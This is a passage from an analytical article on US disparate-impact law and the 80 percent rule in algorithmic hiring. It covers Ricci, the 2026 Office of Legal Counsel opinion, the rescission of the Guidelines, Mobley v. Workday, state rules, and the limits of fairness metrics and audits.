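The city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. Eight lieutenant and seven captain positions were open, which made 17 white candidates, two Hispanic candidates and no Black candidates eligible for immediate promotion. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city discarded the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed then sued for disparate treatment.

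They won by five votes to four. The majority held that the city had rejected the results because of the candidates' race. An employer may do that to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The majority accepted that the ratios were well below 80 percent and met the first step of a claim. But it held that this was "far from" a strong basis, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

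On both points the evidence favoured the exams. The company that wrote them had interviewed officers and ridden with them on duty to find out what the jobs required. One proposed alternative would have cut the weight of the written part from 60 to 30 percent, but nobody had shown that this would identify good officers equally well.

In October 2009, a few months after the *Ricci* decision, Michael Briscoe, a Black candidate for lieutenant, sued the city over the same 60/40 weighting, and in 2011 a federal appeals court allowed the suit to proceed. So a low ratio can expose an employer to lawsuits whether it keeps the procedure or drops it. Under *Ricci*, the employer's best protection is to investigate whether the procedure is job-related and what alternatives exist before acting on the ratio.

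### Changing a model before anyone uses it

*Ricci* concerned people who had already taken the exam, some after months of studying. The majority said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it to offer everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning covers a vendor that drops speaking speed from its interview model after finding a ratio of 0.7.

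In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues warned that correcting an algorithm's results after the fact could raise the same problem as New Haven's decision, and concluded that developers should build in fairness from the start. The law professor Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that they read *Ricci* too broadly. She argued that an employer may audit an algorithm for disparities and change it for future applicants, because no one has yet earned a score under the new model, so the change takes nothing away from anyone.

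The federal government takes the strictest view. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sets it out in a formal opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). According to the Office, even a neutral change intentionally discriminates against members of the group whose share falls if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, the vendor could not drop speaking speed to raise the ratio.

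This view is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. The Office accepts that an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact can be evidence of discriminatory intent. If so, the employer can hardly also be at fault for adopting that practice because it has less impact. The Office also cites as authority a dissent from the Supreme Court's 2024 refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions policy. Kim's reading fits the statute better, because the third step of a claim makes sense only if employers may compare practices by their impact.

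The safest changes are therefore those an employer could justify without mentioning the ratio. If speaking speed has nothing to do with the job, removing it is sensible on any of these views. If several models are equally accurate, choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups is somewhat riskier, because the gap is the reason for the choice. Training a model with a limit on group differences, as Zafar and colleagues do, is riskier still, because the developer uses group membership to shape the model, even though the finished model ignores each applicant's group.

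### Changing scores and repairing data

Employers have much less freedom once they have scores. Section 703(l) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991, forbids an employer to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was ending race norming, in which public employment offices gave employers each applicant's aptitude-test percentile within the applicant's own racial group.

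The separate cut-offs that Lipton and colleagues found most accurate are therefore among the riskiest remedies in hiring. The statute doesn't define an employment-related test, so an employer could argue that a résumé score isn't one. Relying on that argument would be risky, because the employer uses the score for the same purpose as an exam result. The majority in *Ricci* said that reweighting the exam after seeing the results could well have violated the same section.

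Feldman and colleagues' repair has the same problem. It bases each person's new score on their rank within their own group, which is very close to race norming. An employer could reply that it repairs the inputs to a model, not the results of a test. That argument may work for an input such as years of education, but not when the input is itself a test score. The comparison with the Texas admissions law doesn't help much either, because a pupil's school is not a protected attribute.

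The certification test raises far fewer difficulties because it uses group membership only to measure the data. It doesn't change anyone's record or chances.

Employers that act on a ratio have also lost a legal defence. In 1979 the EEOC adopted guidelines that encouraged employers to analyse their own workforces and, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, permitted reasonable voluntary action if the analysis found adverse impact. An employer that followed the guidelines could plead good-faith reliance on the agency. The EEOC withdrew them on July 6, 2026, and DirectEmployers (2026) advises that the defence is no longer available for actions taken after that date. Two Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary affirmative action plans, *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), are still good law, though the Office of Legal Counsel doubts that they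 would survive today.

### The federal retreat

The federal government now opposes the theory of disparate impact and the Guidelines that contain the 80 percent rule. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 set the goal of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC and the Justice Department then stopped using the theory in their own enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

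Under section 4(D), the agencies generally ignore gaps of less than a fifth, and an employer can rebut the inference of discrimination from larger ones. The order's phrase for the treatment of differing outcomes between groups, a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination, is therefore a poor description of that section, though the Justice Department repeated it in its press release.

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. The Office answered on June 9 that they were not. It reasoned that employers who fear liability for a statistical gap will make decisions based on race to avoid such a gap, and that the government may not pressure employers to do what the Constitution forbids the government to do itself. In its view, disparate impact is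 acceptable only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. The Office set three limits, all of which it considers essential.

The first concerns business necessity, which an employer could establish just by showing that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school diplomas are job related, and would impose liability only for practices with no plausible connection to the job.

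Duke Power would probably have won *Griggs* under this standard, because it believed that its requirements would improve the workforce. The Office replies that the facts suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs and introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court ruled for the workers even though it left in place the finding that the company had no discriminatory purpose. Congress declared in the 1991 Act that it was codifying the concepts of business necessity and job-relatedness from *Griggs* and later decisions. The first limit is therefore the weakest of the three as a reading of existing law.

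The second limit is closer to what courts already require. A plaintiff must show that a particular practice caused the gap, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices, and must allege facts supporting this from the start of the lawsuit. Under an exception in the 1991 Act, the court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis. An applicant might use this exception against a model that combines thousands of inputs.

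Under the third limit, the plaintiff must prove that an available alternative has less disparate impact and is equally effective, including in cost. If the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the plaintiff loses. The Office relies partly on *Wards Cove* for this limit, although the 1991 Act refers courts to the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that decision. The Office also cites the earlier *Watson* decision, but only the part that four justices joined. Retraining a hiring model many times, as Hays and colleagues do, could provide unusually direct evidence of an alternative if one version is equally accurate and has a smaller gap.

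### Validation studies and the missing 80 percent

The Office directs its most detailed criticism at validation. Under the Guidelines, a bus company can validate its written test by showing that scores correlate with drivers' later performance. It must then document 34 items that the Guidelines call essential. Validating a test that samples the work itself, such as lifting crates, requires documenting 19 essential items, and validating a test of a general trait that the job requires takes 25. The Office says these requirements go far beyond Title VII and that the typical employer can't understand them. In its view, the expense pushes employers to avoid adverse impact by making race-based decisions instead.

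The opinion never mentions the 80 percent figure or section 4(D). Its argument concerns what an employer must do after someone finds adverse impact, and would be the same if the threshold were 70 or 90 percent. The most relevant passage is a footnote in which the Office asserts that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some protected group, so the Guidelines bring race into nearly every decision. This overlooks the threshold's purpose, which is to disregard small gaps. The Office is right, though, that an employer can't know whether it meets the threshold without counting people by race and sex.

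Law firms disagree about whom the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only the EEOC, which requested it, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding all federal agencies. Other agencies have begun to follow it, but it does not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal government hiring, was the first to change its regulations. Its interim rule removing references to the Guidelines took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. OPM allowed 60 days for comments before deciding whether to keep, revise or withdraw the rule. Federal agencies must still use hiring procedures that are professionally developed and job related.

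On October 16, 2026, the White House office that reviews regulations received separate proposals from the EEOC and the Justice Department to rescind the Guidelines. The government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* still listed both as pending a few days later, and neither agency appears to have published a final rule since. The EEOC's published plan was to finish in November and have the rescission take effect in January 2027, but National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are only estimates. The EEOC has stated that its rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. A separate proposal to end the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements must first go through public comment.

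In October the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The Office of Legal Counsel had criticised similar advice about background checks in its opinion.

Rescission would remove some protection for employers. A firm with a ratio of 0.85 would lose the assurance that federal agencies will generally leave it alone, and a firm with a ratio below 0.8 would lose an officially approved method of showing that its test is job related. Both could still face private lawsuits. Courts could keep using the 80 percent rule as a rule of thumb, because their use of it never depended on an agency order.

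### The replies to the opinion

On July 1, 2026, a group that includes two former EEOC chairs, Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. The group argues that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited not only intentional discrimination but also practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of employment opportunities. It objects that the Office relies on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and neglects the majority's own solution to the conflict between disparate treatment and disparate impact. It also says that the presumption of job-relatedness contradicts the statute, which requires the employer to prove its defence.

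*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) adds that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact and protects every racial group. As an example of what the law can achieve, it cites a settlement the EEOC obtained in 2021 for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers. The company had rejected them because of a test that it could not show was related to the job, though many of them had already done such work successfully.

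The former officials make the stronger argument about the text, but their claim that the Office has no evidence of pressure on employers is less convincing. In 2020, some vendors said publicly that they changed their models when they found adverse impact, and the 80 percent rule was a common benchmark, so employers do respond to the ratio. Removing an irrelevant question is very different from hiring by quota, but the Office treats both as race-based if the motive is to change the racial balance.

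The two sides also disagree about *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office wants the same approach for Title VII. Burrows answers that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race to draw an electoral district, whereas Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are race-neutral. This is a real difference, but *Callais* shows that the current Court is willing to narrow a civil rights statute that Congress had amended to cover discriminatory results. Crowell & Moring expect defendants to use the Office's arguments in future cases.

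The professional society for industrial psychologists, SIOP (2025), raised a more practical objection six months before the opinion. It warned that without the Guidelines managers could define merit however they liked, and it cited research that well-designed, validated selection procedures can raise productivity by 20 to 50 percent. SIOP's members make a living from validation studies, but the Office doesn't explain how an employer would discover without such studies that a plausible test fails to predict performance.

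### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched case that began in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that algorithmic screening tools from Workday, a software company that serves many employers, discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants may join, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025).

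The central question is whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin thought common evidence could resolve this regardless of how much weight each employer gave the tool's recommendations. Under New York's Local Law 144, by contrast, that weight helps determine whether a tool needs an audit.

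The age claim depends on neither the 80 percent rule nor the June opinion. Section 4(D) covers only race, sex and ethnic groups, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly did not address age discrimination. The claim's main legal weakness is that the age discrimination statute may allow only employees, not job applicants, to bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have held that applicants can't bring them, according to HR Dive. Lin ruled that they can, and on July 6, 2026, refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to the case log in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

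Two weeks earlier Lin had allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain the reasoning in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs its tools and scores applicants from its headquarters in California, so the state's law can apply even to people who live elsewhere. Workday can also be directly liable for its own part in hiring decisions, whether or not the employers are liable. Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. All these rulings concern which claims may proceed, not whether the tools have a disparate impact.

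Lin also ruled in June that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protects it. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* advises employers to keep analysing their hiring data, but under a lawyer's direction. Privilege may encourage employers to test more honestly, since a bad ratio is less likely to become evidence against them, but it also keeps the ratio from applicants who need it to prove their case. An employer that used its testing as a defence would probably have to disclose at least some of it.

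### State rules on automated hiring

State law limits how much the federal retreat can change for employers. California's regulations on automated decision systems, in effect since October 1, 2025, apply the state's existing ban on employment discrimination, including disparate impact, to software that screens or ranks applicants. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. A court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. California does not require a particular ratio, but its employment regulations have long adopted the federal Guidelines by reference. The 80 percent rule could therefore remain in effect in California, where it began, after the federal text is gone.

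Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026. Under the amended Act, an employer may not use artificial intelligence in recruitment, hiring or promotion if the effect is discrimination against a protected group, and may not use zip codes as a proxy for one. It must also tell applicants and employees that it uses such software. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold either, so a court would have to decide how large a disparity counts as discrimination.

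Colorado's 2024 law, as passed, required both developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and left enforcement to the attorney general instead of private plaintiffs. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026. Industry groups and the governor have pressed for a narrower law since the 2024 law passed, so employers should check the current text before basing a compliance programme on the original duties.

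## Whether a ratio threshold captures discrimination

Lawyers, computer scientists and employers disagree about how strongly a ratio below 0.8 indicates discrimination. Some critics think the threshold allows too much discrimination, while others think a gap in outcomes is no evidence of discrimination.

### The case for a threshold

A threshold is attractive mainly because it is easy to apply. Anyone who knows how many people were assessed and how many were selected in each of two groups can calculate the ratio without seeing the algorithm, and two people who start from the same counts will get the same answer. According to Watkins and colleagues, Eleanor Holmes Norton, who chaired the EEOC in 1978, had as many as 80,000 investigations a year to handle and needed a way to choose among them.

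The figure of 80 percent may have had an equally practical origin. Watkins and colleagues quote a practitioner's handbook by Dan Biddle, which says California's committee chose it as a compromise between a group that wanted 70 percent and a group that wanted 90. This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with the lack of any calculation behind the figure.

The ratio also needs no record of who would have done the job well, so bias in such records can't distort it. Even critics such as Raghavan and Kim count this as an advantage. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, calls equal selection rates a suitable standard where the recorded outcomes are untrustworthy.

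A low ratio is a reason to investigate possible discrimination, but it doesn't settle whether discrimination occurred. Raghavan and Kim call comparisons of selection rates "aspirational" because they prompt people to ask why groups fare differently instead of accepting existing inequalities as given.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge limits to their definition. They note in their introduction that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", that disparate impact is not itself illegal, and that business necessity can excuse it. They also say that their framework is tied to US law and that recorded outcomes may be faulty. For example, the exam in *Ricci* may not have measured who would make a good fire officer.

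### One guideline in place of a body of law

Watkins and colleagues argue that such caveats did not prevent the damage. In their account, computer scientists took one enforcement guideline, gave it the name of the whole legal doctrine, and applied it in fields where the law does not use it. They call this "epistemic trespassing", the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for experts passing judgement in a field where they lack competence.

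They trace the change by rewriting section 4(D) one step at a time. The original describes what federal agencies will "generally" regard as evidence of adverse impact in employment decisions. Removing the agencies turns this statement about evidence into a definition. Replacing "selection" with any positive outcome extends the rule from jobs to loans, bail and medical care. The last steps reduce the groups to two and compare the minority with the majority instead of with the most successful group, which gives Definition 1.1.

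The law differs outside employment. Federal fair lending regulations do not mention the 80 percent rule when addressing disparate impact, and the Justice Department's manual on discrimination in federally funded programmes warned that the rule does not suit every kind of disparity. Software that applies a 0.8 threshold to mortgages therefore uses a standard that lending regulators never adopted.

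Watkins and colleagues found the 80 percent threshold in most of the fairness toolkits they examined. Aequitas, an open-source toolkit, passes a model if a group's rate is between 80 and 125 percent of the reference group's, and it applies this range to false-positive rates as well as selection rates. The hiring vendor pymetrics calls 0.8 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" in its Audit-AI toolkit. Microsoft's Fairlearn has no recommended threshold, but the researchers found a data scientist who looked for one there and then took 0.8 from AI Fairness 360 instead. By February 2022, users had downloaded these toolkits at least 600,000 times.

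The charge applies in part to Feldman and colleagues. They consulted people with legal knowledge, and their introduction describes the law more accurately than the toolkits do, but the rest of their paper is less careful. They write about repairing data to a "legal value", and they apply the threshold to age and credit, although section 4(D) covers neither. They also give Bob the task of verifying that Alice's algorithm is not liable for a claim of disparate impact, which no calculation of selection rates can establish.

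Feldman and colleagues chose 0.8 because they wanted to generalise the federal four-fifths rule. Watkins and colleagues defend them by saying that they chose the value for "notational convenience only", but in the original paper that phrase refers to labelling the minority 0 and the majority 1.

The criticism is therefore fair about the name and the claims about legality, but it doesn't affect the mathematics, since the limits on selection rates would still hold if the paper had called its measure a selection ratio. Watkins and colleagues also admit they can't show that the paper caused the toolkits to adopt the threshold. A new name would prevent some misunderstandings, but a company under pressure to show a good number could still aim for the threshold.

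### When the check becomes a target

Because of that pressure, Raghavan and Kim warn about using the ratio as a target. The easiest way to improve the ratio may be unrelated to fairness.

Suppose a firm hires 20 of 100 majority applicants and 12 of 100 minority applicants. The selection rates are 20 and 12 percent, a ratio of 0.60. The firm then advertises more widely and rejects all 50 additional majority applicants who apply. The majority rate falls to 13.3 percent (20 of 150) and the ratio rises to 0.90, though the firm has hired the same 32 people. Even 34 additional majority applicants, all rejected, would have been enough for the firm to pass the 80 percent rule.

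A significance test does not protect against this. With ten times as many people at every step, the original gap would be 4.9 standard errors, which chance is unlikely to explain, but the extra rejections would reduce it to 1.0, which is not statistically significant.

A developer can do the same thing with test data. Adding five well-qualified minority members, all of whom the model selects, raises the minority rate to 17 out of 105 and the ratio to 0.81. Raghavan and Kim give a similar example. Such additions are also harder to detect, because outsiders seldom see the test data. A regulator could supply the data itself, but Raghavan and Kim doubt that this is practical. A model that scores video interviews needs videos, a model that scores questionnaires needs answers to those questions, and no common data set would suit both.

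Some checks would catch the padded pool. An auditor comparing one year with the next could notice that the minority share of applicants fell from 50 to 40 percent while the minority share of hires stayed at 37.5 percent. If the 50 newcomers lacked a basic qualification that the job really requires, excluding unqualified applicants from the count would restore the ratio of 0.60. An auditor would need the counts behind the ratio to run these checks, and a reason to run them.

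A target can also fail when nobody cheats. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a separate model for each kind of job recommended or rejected them. Pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model. Across all applications, its models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

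The federal guidelines require a separate calculation for each job, which gave different results. In 10.6 percent of the 772 positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black people went to these positions. Only 40 percent of applicants stated their race, so the exact shares are uncertain. A likely reason these results differ from pymetrics' own figures is that the applicants differed from the people on whom the company had tested its models. Nothing in the study suggests that the company padded its figures.

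There is still a case for keeping the target. Raghavan and Kim accept that pressure to equalise selection rates can lead firms to look for equally accurate models with smaller gaps in those rates. Some of those firms would probably not have looked without that pressure.

### What two selection rates leave out

A firm that hires by lottery will have a selection-rate ratio close to 1, although a lottery does not identify who can do the job. Raghavan and Kim use this case to show that equal selection rates are not evidence of validity. A procedure that works for only one group is more troubling.

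Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and half of each group would do well. The firm selects 40 from each, so the ratio of selection rates is 1. Its test works for the majority, and 36 of the 40 selected do well. For the minority the test works no better than chance, so about 20 of the 40 do well. The firm's records then show a success rate of 90 percent for the majority and about 50 percent for the minority, and the firm will train its next model on those records.

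*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) warns that a firm could deliberately hire poorly qualified members of a minority at the required rate, then cite their poor results as a reason to stop hiring from that group. The paper calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It argues more generally that equal rates protect groups but can leave individuals with blatantly unfair results.

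In an appendix, Feldman and colleagues answer a version of this objection in which a firm interviews both groups equally but hires from them unequally. They reply that their test measures who is hired. That deals with sham interviews, but not with a firm that hires weak minority candidates while rejecting strong ones. Bad hires would harm such a firm, so the trick is more plausible where a poor selection does little harm, as with an interview or an advertisement.

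A model can also choose the wrong people by accident. Suppose the strongest students in one group study engineering and those in another study economics. A model that favors engineering in both groups may select from them at the same rate, but it will pass over the best candidates in the second group. Feldman and colleagues reply that one could calculate the ratio for each combination of group and field of study. They concede, however, that field of study is not a protected attribute, so the model's selections would be legal.

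The ratio also leaves out people whom an employer has deterred from applying. Section 4(D) makes an exception for them but offers no way to count them. Some software is used where no one has applied. Suppose a recruiter's search tool recommends seven men and three women from a platform with 500 profiles of each sex. The ratio is 0.43 if the pool is the whole platform, but 1 if the pool is the 140 men and 60 women on it who work in the relevant industry. Raghavan and Kim point out that a firm can choose whichever pool suits it.

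A ratio for one job also doesn't measure whether the same person is rejected elsewhere. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues found that the models rejected 4 percent from all ten, more than expected by chance. An employer could have a perfect ratio and still reject an applicant whom nine others had rejected for much the same reason.

### Are unequal outcomes evidence at all?

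The opposite objection is that groups may differ in experience, education or interest in a job, so unequal outcomes alone do not show how an employer treats people. Clarence Thomas raised a version of it as chairman of the EEOC. A perfectly accurate classifier can fail the 80 percent rule when groups have different success rates, which supports the objection. *Machine learning fairness notions* also calls equal selection rates misleading in that situation.

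As the objection shows, a low ratio can't prove discrimination, but it can still be useful evidence. Suppose that 20 of every 100 hiring procedures contain an unjustified barrier, and that the ratio is below 0.8 in 80 percent of those procedures and 40 percent of the others. Then 16 procedures with a barrier and 32 without one have low ratios. A third of the procedures with low ratios therefore contain a barrier, compared with a fifth of all procedures. That would justify asking the employer some questions, but not concluding that it discriminated.

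How strongly a low ratio suggests a barrier depends on how much more often low ratios occur with a barrier than without one. If they were equally common, a low ratio would carry no information about whether a barrier exists. Nobody knows the true rates, and they surely vary between jobs. Differences in qualifications probably matter more among applicants for surgical posts than among applicants for warehouse loading jobs.

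Much also depends on what "discrimination" means. As evidence of intent, a gap in selection rates is often weak. *Griggs* asked whether a requirement excluded Black workers without helping the company to choose good ones. For that question, the gap is half of the wrong itself, and the employer's evidence about the job settles the other half. (The argument that this pushes employers towards quotas is a separate one, about their incentives.)

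One compromise is to compare only applicants with the same qualifications. This works when the job requires those qualifications, but otherwise it can hide a barrier. Suppose 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants have a diploma, and a firm hires half of the diploma holders and no one else. It hires 30 white applicants and 15 Black applicants, so the ratio of Black to white selection rates is 0.5. Among diploma holders, the ratio is 1. If the job doesn't require a diploma, the second ratio hides the effect of an unnecessary requirement. Someone therefore has to decide which qualifications are legitimate before calculating the ratio, and the parties to a case like *Griggs* disagree about that decision.

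### The proposed alternatives

Each of the main alternatives needs information that a simple ratio does not:

| Method | What it requires | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | Each person's group and the decision | A gap in selection rates | Whether the gap is justified |
| Validity evidence | Records of how people performed | Poor predictions, overall or for one group | Bias in those records |
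| Search for another model | The training data and procedure | A gap the firm could have avoided | Alternatives outside the search |
| Causal test | A way to run the tool on altered applications | Different treatment of otherwise identical applicants | A neutral requirement that excludes one group |
| Similar treatment | An agreed measure of how alike applicants are | Unequal treatment of comparable people | Bias in the measure |

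The last row is Dwork and colleagues' own proposal. They want a classifier to treat similar people similarly, and for a yes-or-no decision their condition is

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

where p is a person's chance of selection and d is the distance between two people for the purpose of the job, from 0 to 1. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 60 percent chance, the other's must be between 55 and 65 percent. An ordinary pass mark breaks this rule, because it gives someone with 70 points a certain yes and someone with 69 a certain no. The decisions near the line would have to be partly random.

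A computer can find the most useful classifier that satisfies the condition, but it can't supply the similarity measure d. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose d and the public to debate it. They call justifying the assumption that such a measure is available one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They also prove that their condition guarantees equal selection rates only if the two groups are close together under d. People who disagree about whether groups differ in qualifications would therefore disagree about d in the same way.

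### Evidence that the tool works

Raghavan and Kim recommend that developers test validity before anyone uses a model, because that is when they have records with known outcomes. The developer sets aside some of these records and runs the model on them, using the cut-off the employer intends to use. It then reports what share of the people selected did well, and what share of all the people who did well were selected. Repeating the calculation for each group would expose the test that works only for the majority, since 90 percent of the majority applicants it selects succeed but only 50 percent of the minority applicants it selects do.

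The developer of a scoring model also checks calibration, meaning whether people with the same score succeed at the same rate in each group. If 70 percent of men with a certain score succeed but 85 percent of women with that score do, women's scores are too low relative to men's.

All of this relies on recorded outcomes, such as supervisors' ratings, which may be biased. Raghavan and Kim suggest looking for such bias by training a separate model for each group and comparing the models. If very different attributes predict success in the two groups, similar people may have received different ratings. They admit that technical checks can't fully detect this problem, which is a good reason to keep the impact ratio as well.

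### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A valid model may still produce a larger gap between groups than necessary, because models with the same overall accuracy can give conflicting predictions for particular people (*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, 2025). *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) summarises an argument by Emily Black and colleagues that the business necessity defence makes little sense for a model when others are equally accurate. They want firms to search for a less discriminatory model before anyone sues. That would be a considerable change, because Raghavan and Kim report that very few lawsuits succeed by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

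A firm might object that accuracy requires some gap. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated when this is true. They measure a classifier's usefulness as its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, with a weight λ on the second. If group 1 has the higher success rate, a classifier with no gap and at least equal usefulness exists whenever the current one scores no more than

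U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would succeed and fail, and b₁ and b₂ are the groups' success rates. With 100 people in each group, success rates of 50 and 35 percent, and λ = 1, U* is about 0.87. A model that selects 80 percent of the applicants who would succeed and 20 percent of those who would fail scores only 0.60, so its owner can't claim that the gap is mathematically unavoidable.

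The calculation assumes someone knows every person's true outcome, so it proves that a better classifier exists, but not that anyone can build it from real data. Laufer and colleagues show that finding the least discriminatory classifier is computationally intractable in general, but that a firm with full information could efficiently get very close. In a test on the Adult income data, they trained up to 100 random forests and kept the one with the smallest gap on separate records. On average, this reduced the gap on new data with no loss of usefulness.

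Sceptics worry that a search could go on forever. The stopping rule from Hays and colleagues, mentioned earlier, addresses this with a formula. If u is the smallest gap found so far, t is the number of models trained, and δ is the acceptable risk of error, then

expected gain from one more model ≤ u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

With u at 5 percentage points and δ at 5 percent, the limit is 0.56 points after 61 models and 0.09 points after 501. The firm stops when the limit falls below the cost of another model divided by the value it places on removing a unit of the gap. Someone who knows when a firm stopped can infer how little it valued a smaller gap.

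In the experiments, the gaps often differed by about 20 points between trained models, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5. Renting the computers to train about four million models would have cost roughly $165. Commercial lenders use far more data, which makes each model more expensive to train and probably makes the models more similar, so the gains in industry may be smaller.

Judging a proposed alternative in court is harder. Laufer and colleagues imagine a rule that selects everyone who succeeded in the firm's old records and everyone in the pool of recent applicants. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and shows no gap in selection rates between groups of recent applicants, but no employer could use it. A rejected applicant's expert could produce subtler versions by trying many models on data that the firm didn't have when it chose its model. The researchers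 therefore want courts to ask whether one could reasonably expect the alternative to perform well on future applicants. They favour using only data available before deployment to decide whether the firm did wrong, and allowing later data when the aim is to improve future decisions.

Firms can also abuse the freedom to choose among plausible models. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes a lender that trains many such models and keeps one that gives a chosen applicant the answer the lender wants. Even an audit of the final model's code would find nothing wrong. A search for a model with a smaller gap between groups looks the same from outside, so the firm needs to record every model it trained and the reason for its choice. That record may also create legal risk, because the federal government now questions the practice of choosing a model for its smaller gap.

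### Changing the name and nothing else

A causal test checks whether the decision would have been different if the applicant had belonged to another group. The tester changes only the name or another sign of race or sex, as in the résumé experiments described earlier, and counts how often the decision changes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes such tests for individual decisions by applicant tracking systems.

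A test of statistical significance can detect effects too small to violate the 80 percent rule. In *AgentFairBench*, names had a statistically significant effect in four comparisons after correction for the number of tests, but the ratio was below 0.8 in only one of them.

Duke Power would have passed a causal test. If the tester changed a worker's race but left the missing diploma alone, the company's rule would still have excluded the worker. The test detects disparate treatment but not disparate impact. The pymetrics games had no names to change, yet some of the models had ratios well below 0.8. A tester could instead ask how an applicant's education would have differed if they had belonged to another group, but the answer would depend on a theory of how society works, and the employer and the applicant would probably disagree about that theory.

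### Reporting several measures together

Raghavan and Kim would keep comparisons of selection rates and add tests of validity, both overall and by group, and of calibration. A thorough audit requires running the validity tests on the developer's records, where the outcomes are known, and then recalculating the ratio on live decisions.

The combination can distinguish between tools with the same ratio. Suppose two tools have a ratio of 0.70. The first predicts performance equally well for both groups, and a documented search has found no equally accurate model with a smaller gap. The second predicts no better than chance for the minority. An employer could reasonably defend the first tool but should withdraw the second. A third tool with a ratio of 0.95 would also need attention if its predictions for the minority were worthless, but the 80 percent rule would not flag it.

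Using more measures also makes it easier for a firm to pick figures that make it look good. Raghavan and Kim accept that audits can't be fully standardised, and would require firms to document which applicants, outcomes, cut-offs and measures they chose for the audit. They also argue that passing an audit should never protect a firm from a later claim, because immunity would give it a strong reason to manipulate the audit.
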